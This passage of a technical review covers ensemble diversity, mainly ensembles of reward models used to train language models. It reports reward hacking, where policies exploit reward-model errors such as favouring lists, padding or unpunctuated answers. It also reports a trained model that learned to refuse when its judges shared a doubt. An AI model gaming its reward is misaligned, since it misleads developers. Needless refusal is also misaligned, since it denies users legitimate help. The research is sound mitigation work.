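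What to push apart may also depend on the architecture. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, trained networks to predict the solutions of physical equations, such as the flow of heat through a material. Their method, DiverseNO, gives one network $M$ output heads with last-layer weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and adds

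$$-\frac{2\lambda}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<k}\lVert\theta_m-\theta_k\rVert^2$$

to the training loss. On the heat equation, with the material's conductivity outside the training range, this gave lower errors and better uncertainty estimates than pushing apart the heads' outputs or gradients. It was also less sensitive to the choice of $\lambda$.

Distance between weights is a poor measure of diversity for whole networks, but it works better for heads that take the same features $h(x)$ as input. If the heads are linear, their predictions differ by $(\theta_m-\theta_k)\cdot h(x)$. Training keeps this difference small on the training inputs, so the weights can move apart only in directions where the features of those inputs have almost no component. The heads disagree on an OOD input whose features have a large component in those directions. The outputs are also unbounded numbers, which avoids the problem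 that Abe and colleagues found with confident classifiers.

Mouli and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that kept the ID error within 10% of the best, because choosing it by validation error alone would set it to zero. DiverseNO's uncertainty estimates were about as good as those of ten separate networks, and for a similar amount of computation its squared error was 49% to 80% lower. The spread between heads also indicated where predictions needed correcting, and using it to adjust solutions so that they obeyed conservation laws improved OOD accuracy by up to 34%.

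### Trusting different models in different regions

A plain average gives every model the same weight everywhere. If models are good at different kinds of input, weights that vary with the input could do better. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, tested this on 12 regression problems with distribution shifts, such as a change of place or time. They divided the target inputs into eight regions and compared separate weights for each region with one set of weights for all eight. They used the same five types of model for each problem, including a random forest and a small neural network.

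The amount of disagreement between the models barely predicted whether regional weights would help. Its rank correlation with the actual gain was 0.02. Two models can disagree widely while one is better everywhere, and then there is no reason to switch between them. Estimating the gain on 205 labelled target examples, with separate examples for fitting the weights and measuring the error, gave a correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain. Adding four more problems lowered this to 0.83.

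Zhou and Lin also built a selector that uses fixed weights unless a more flexible combination does reliably better on held-out target labels. In 12 new runs, it always matched or beat the fixed weights. It chose a flexible combination twice, reducing the error by 11% and 16%, and rejected one whose error would have been more than 30 times that of the fixed weights.

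## Diverse reward models for training language models

When developers train a language model on human preferences, the training itself creates a distribution shift, whereas in the earlier sections the shift came from outside, for example from a new hospital. Since 2023, researchers have tried to limit the resulting errors with ensembles of reward models, and at least one of these ensembles used an explicit diversity term.

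### How optimisation creates the shift

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a score for an answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, with a record of which one people preferred. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other, the reward model $r$ gives the observed choice a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}},$$

and training makes this probability as high as possible over all the pairs.

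Developers then use the scores to improve the policy, the model that writes the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust its weights to raise the average score, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from its original ones. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

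Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, and these may differ from anything in the preference data. Eventually the score can keep rising while the answers get worse by human standards, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. The problem resembles the measurement tampering on which Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, because the score and the real goal match on the training data but not everywhere.

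### Combining several scores

Testing this with people is expensive, so *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a simulation introduced by Gao and others. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters was used instead of people to label the preference data and score the final answers. The ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

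They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 versus 1.5, because of a single high score. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 versus 1, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 1.5 versus 0.

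With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

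### Different pretraining, different errors

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal, D'Amour and colleagues treated overoptimisation as a result of underspecification. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. But when two of the largest reward models scored the same 64 summaries of a Reddit post, they gave the top score to the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed, and 26% if they didn't.

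They then compared ensembles of five reward models whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same policy. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble averaged its members' scores.

| Task | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning | Different pretraining |
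|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model not trained on those data also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models, but its ratings showed a significant advantage for different pretraining only on the summaries.

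A single larger reward model can do about as well as an ensemble of smaller ones. An ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, 3.85 billion parameters in total, had a win rate of 85.0% on summaries, about the same as one 3-billion-parameter model. On assistant replies, the ensemble did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

Even separate pretraining left some errors in place. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, several habits appeared whether the reward came from the ensemble or from one of its members:

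- The share of assistant replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to fault but less informative.

The people who provided the preference data had only slightly favoured summaries that were longer and copied more. All the reward models learned this tendency and extended it to lengths far beyond those in the data, so they agreed about the new answers. Ensembles of networks often underestimate their uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, and optimisation leads the policy towards such inputs.

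### An explicit diversity term

Pretraining several models is expensive. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, instead made the members of a cheap ensemble differ through the training objective. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction, so that member $n$ uses

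$$W+B_nA_n,$$

where $A_n$ has only a few rows and $B_n$ only a few columns. An ensemble of five needs one copy of $W$ and five corrections. For a reward model based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the trainable part was 1.25% of the total.

Such members tend to be too alike, so Zhai and colleagues stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ on top of one another to form a matrix $A$. Training maximises the fit to the preference data plus

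$$\lambda\,\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}.$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert A\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio $\lVert A\rVert_*/\lVert A\rVert_F$ is larger when the rows point in many different directions. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if both rows are $(1,0)$, and about 1.41 if they are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

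This term compares the members' weights rather than their scores. As with the gradient penalty, members can therefore satisfy it by using different copies of the same information, such as the length of the answer. The objective also fits only the members' average score to the preferences, so it doesn't require each member to be accurate.

During reinforcement learning, disagreement lowers the reward. If $\bar r$ is the members' average score for an answer and $u$ is the standard deviation of their scores, the policy receives

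$$\bar r-\beta(u-\bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average disagreement on all earlier answers. An answer therefore loses reward only if it causes more disagreement than usual.

An ablation gives modest support for the diversity term. On held-out preferences, the Llama 2 ensemble was 71.0% accurate without the term and 72.0% with it. For a smaller model, accuracy was 69.7% either way. Calibration error also fell slightly for the larger model, from 0.496 to 0.485, but the measure is doubtful. Its formula appears to group examples by how far the preferred answer outscores the other, so nearly every group is entirely right or entirely wrong, and even a well-calibrated model would have a large error.

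A more useful comparison tracked how much the reward models in each ensemble disagreed while a policy trained on their average score. Without the diversity term, disagreement rose quickly at the start, when the answers were still improving, so it didn't separate good answers from overoptimised ones. With the term, disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved further from its starting point.

But making the reward models more diverse did not by itself prevent overoptimisation. The gold score still fell when Zhai and colleagues trained the policy on the diverse ensemble's average, and stopped falling only when they added the disagreement penalty. They did not compare the final policies from diverse and ordinary LoRA ensembles with the penalty applied to both, so it is unclear how much the diversity term contributed to the improvement.

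Other evidence suggests that an ensemble that uses less compute can work without such a term. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one shared reward model gave gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. Either the heads differed enough without the term, or the separate models were not very diverse.

Disagreement is also a poor guide to quality on ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from different seeds and compared their disagreement with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, so penalising disagreement there mostly adds noise. It was −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to make the two models disagree. This correlation was stronger partly because one model scored all of these answers fairly highly, so large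 disagreement meant a low score from the other.

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between reward models to find and correct their mistakes. They trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low, then added about 1,000 of these to the preference data as the worse answer in a pair. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attempts to fool three leading reward models had succeeded. One of those models gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Ordinary policies trained with the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The researchers acknowledge that the search misses bad answers that every reward model scores highly.

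### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Suppose four reward models score three answers to a question, one of which is padded. Each model makes its own errors, and all four also overrate the padded answer by 2 points.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.7 |
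| Off topic | 0 | 6 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Correct but padded | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.7 |

Model 1 alone would give the off-topic answer the highest score. Averaging the models' scores cancels that error, but the padded answer then scores higher than the better, short one. Subtracting the standard deviation doesn't help, because it is the same for those two answers. The spread in the ambiguity decomposition doesn't reflect shared errors either, since adding the same error to every model's score leaves it unchanged.

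*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) analyses this for any number of evaluators. As with the networks averaged in DiWA, adding more evaluators reduces only the part of the error variance that they don't share. If each evaluator has an error variance of 1 and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is 0.5, the averaged error has a variance of 0.625 for four evaluators and 0.505 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.5. Afrin and Shihab also prove that it's impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every evaluator overrates padded answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if padding really made answers 2 points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality, such as a checked answer or a human judgement.

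Stronger optimisation makes a shared error more harmful. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, in which the trained policy gives an answer $y$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the policy before training. In the example, the padded answer's average score is 1 point above the short one's. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the padded answer over the short one by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 2.7 at $\lambda=1$ and about 148 at $\lambda=0.2$. With the true scores, the odds would fall by the same factors.

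Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on an ensemble of reward models, drawn independently from the same training process, gives a result closer to training on that process's average reward function as the ensemble grows. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ reward models. A large ensemble therefore removes the problem if the average is correct, but if the average contains a shared bias, the policy converges on that bias, as with the lists and long summaries. This result is theoretical, and their experiments did not include ensembles.

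### Measuring shared errors

An ensemble's benefit therefore depends on how strongly real evaluators' errors correlate. Afrin and Shihab measured this correlation for reward models from several families. An ensemble of four had about the same error variance as 1.5 independent models would. The true figure could be higher than 1.5, because they estimated quality with another reward model, whose mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

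In a cleaner test, five reward models scored 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, where the right answer was known. The attempt with the highest average score was correct on 10.0% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct attempt. Using five models instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other selection rules tested, including the minimum score and a penalty for disagreement, reliably chose more correct attempts than the average.

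Evaluators from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

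independent votes. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset the best model won clearly, by 84.2% to 77.7%. The nine were also worth about two votes on a task that asked which of two answers was better, which is closer to what a reward model does.

Kohli's judges scored fixed examples, but a policy in training can learn to exploit mistakes that the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model using the average verdict of four evaluators from different developers as the reward. One of the evaluators was the model itself. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on mathematics problems rose at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

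Training can also turn a mild error shared by judges into a fixed rule. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026) found that when judges shared a doubt, the model trained on their scores learned to refuse. Replacing the single judge with a jury did not remove the refusal.
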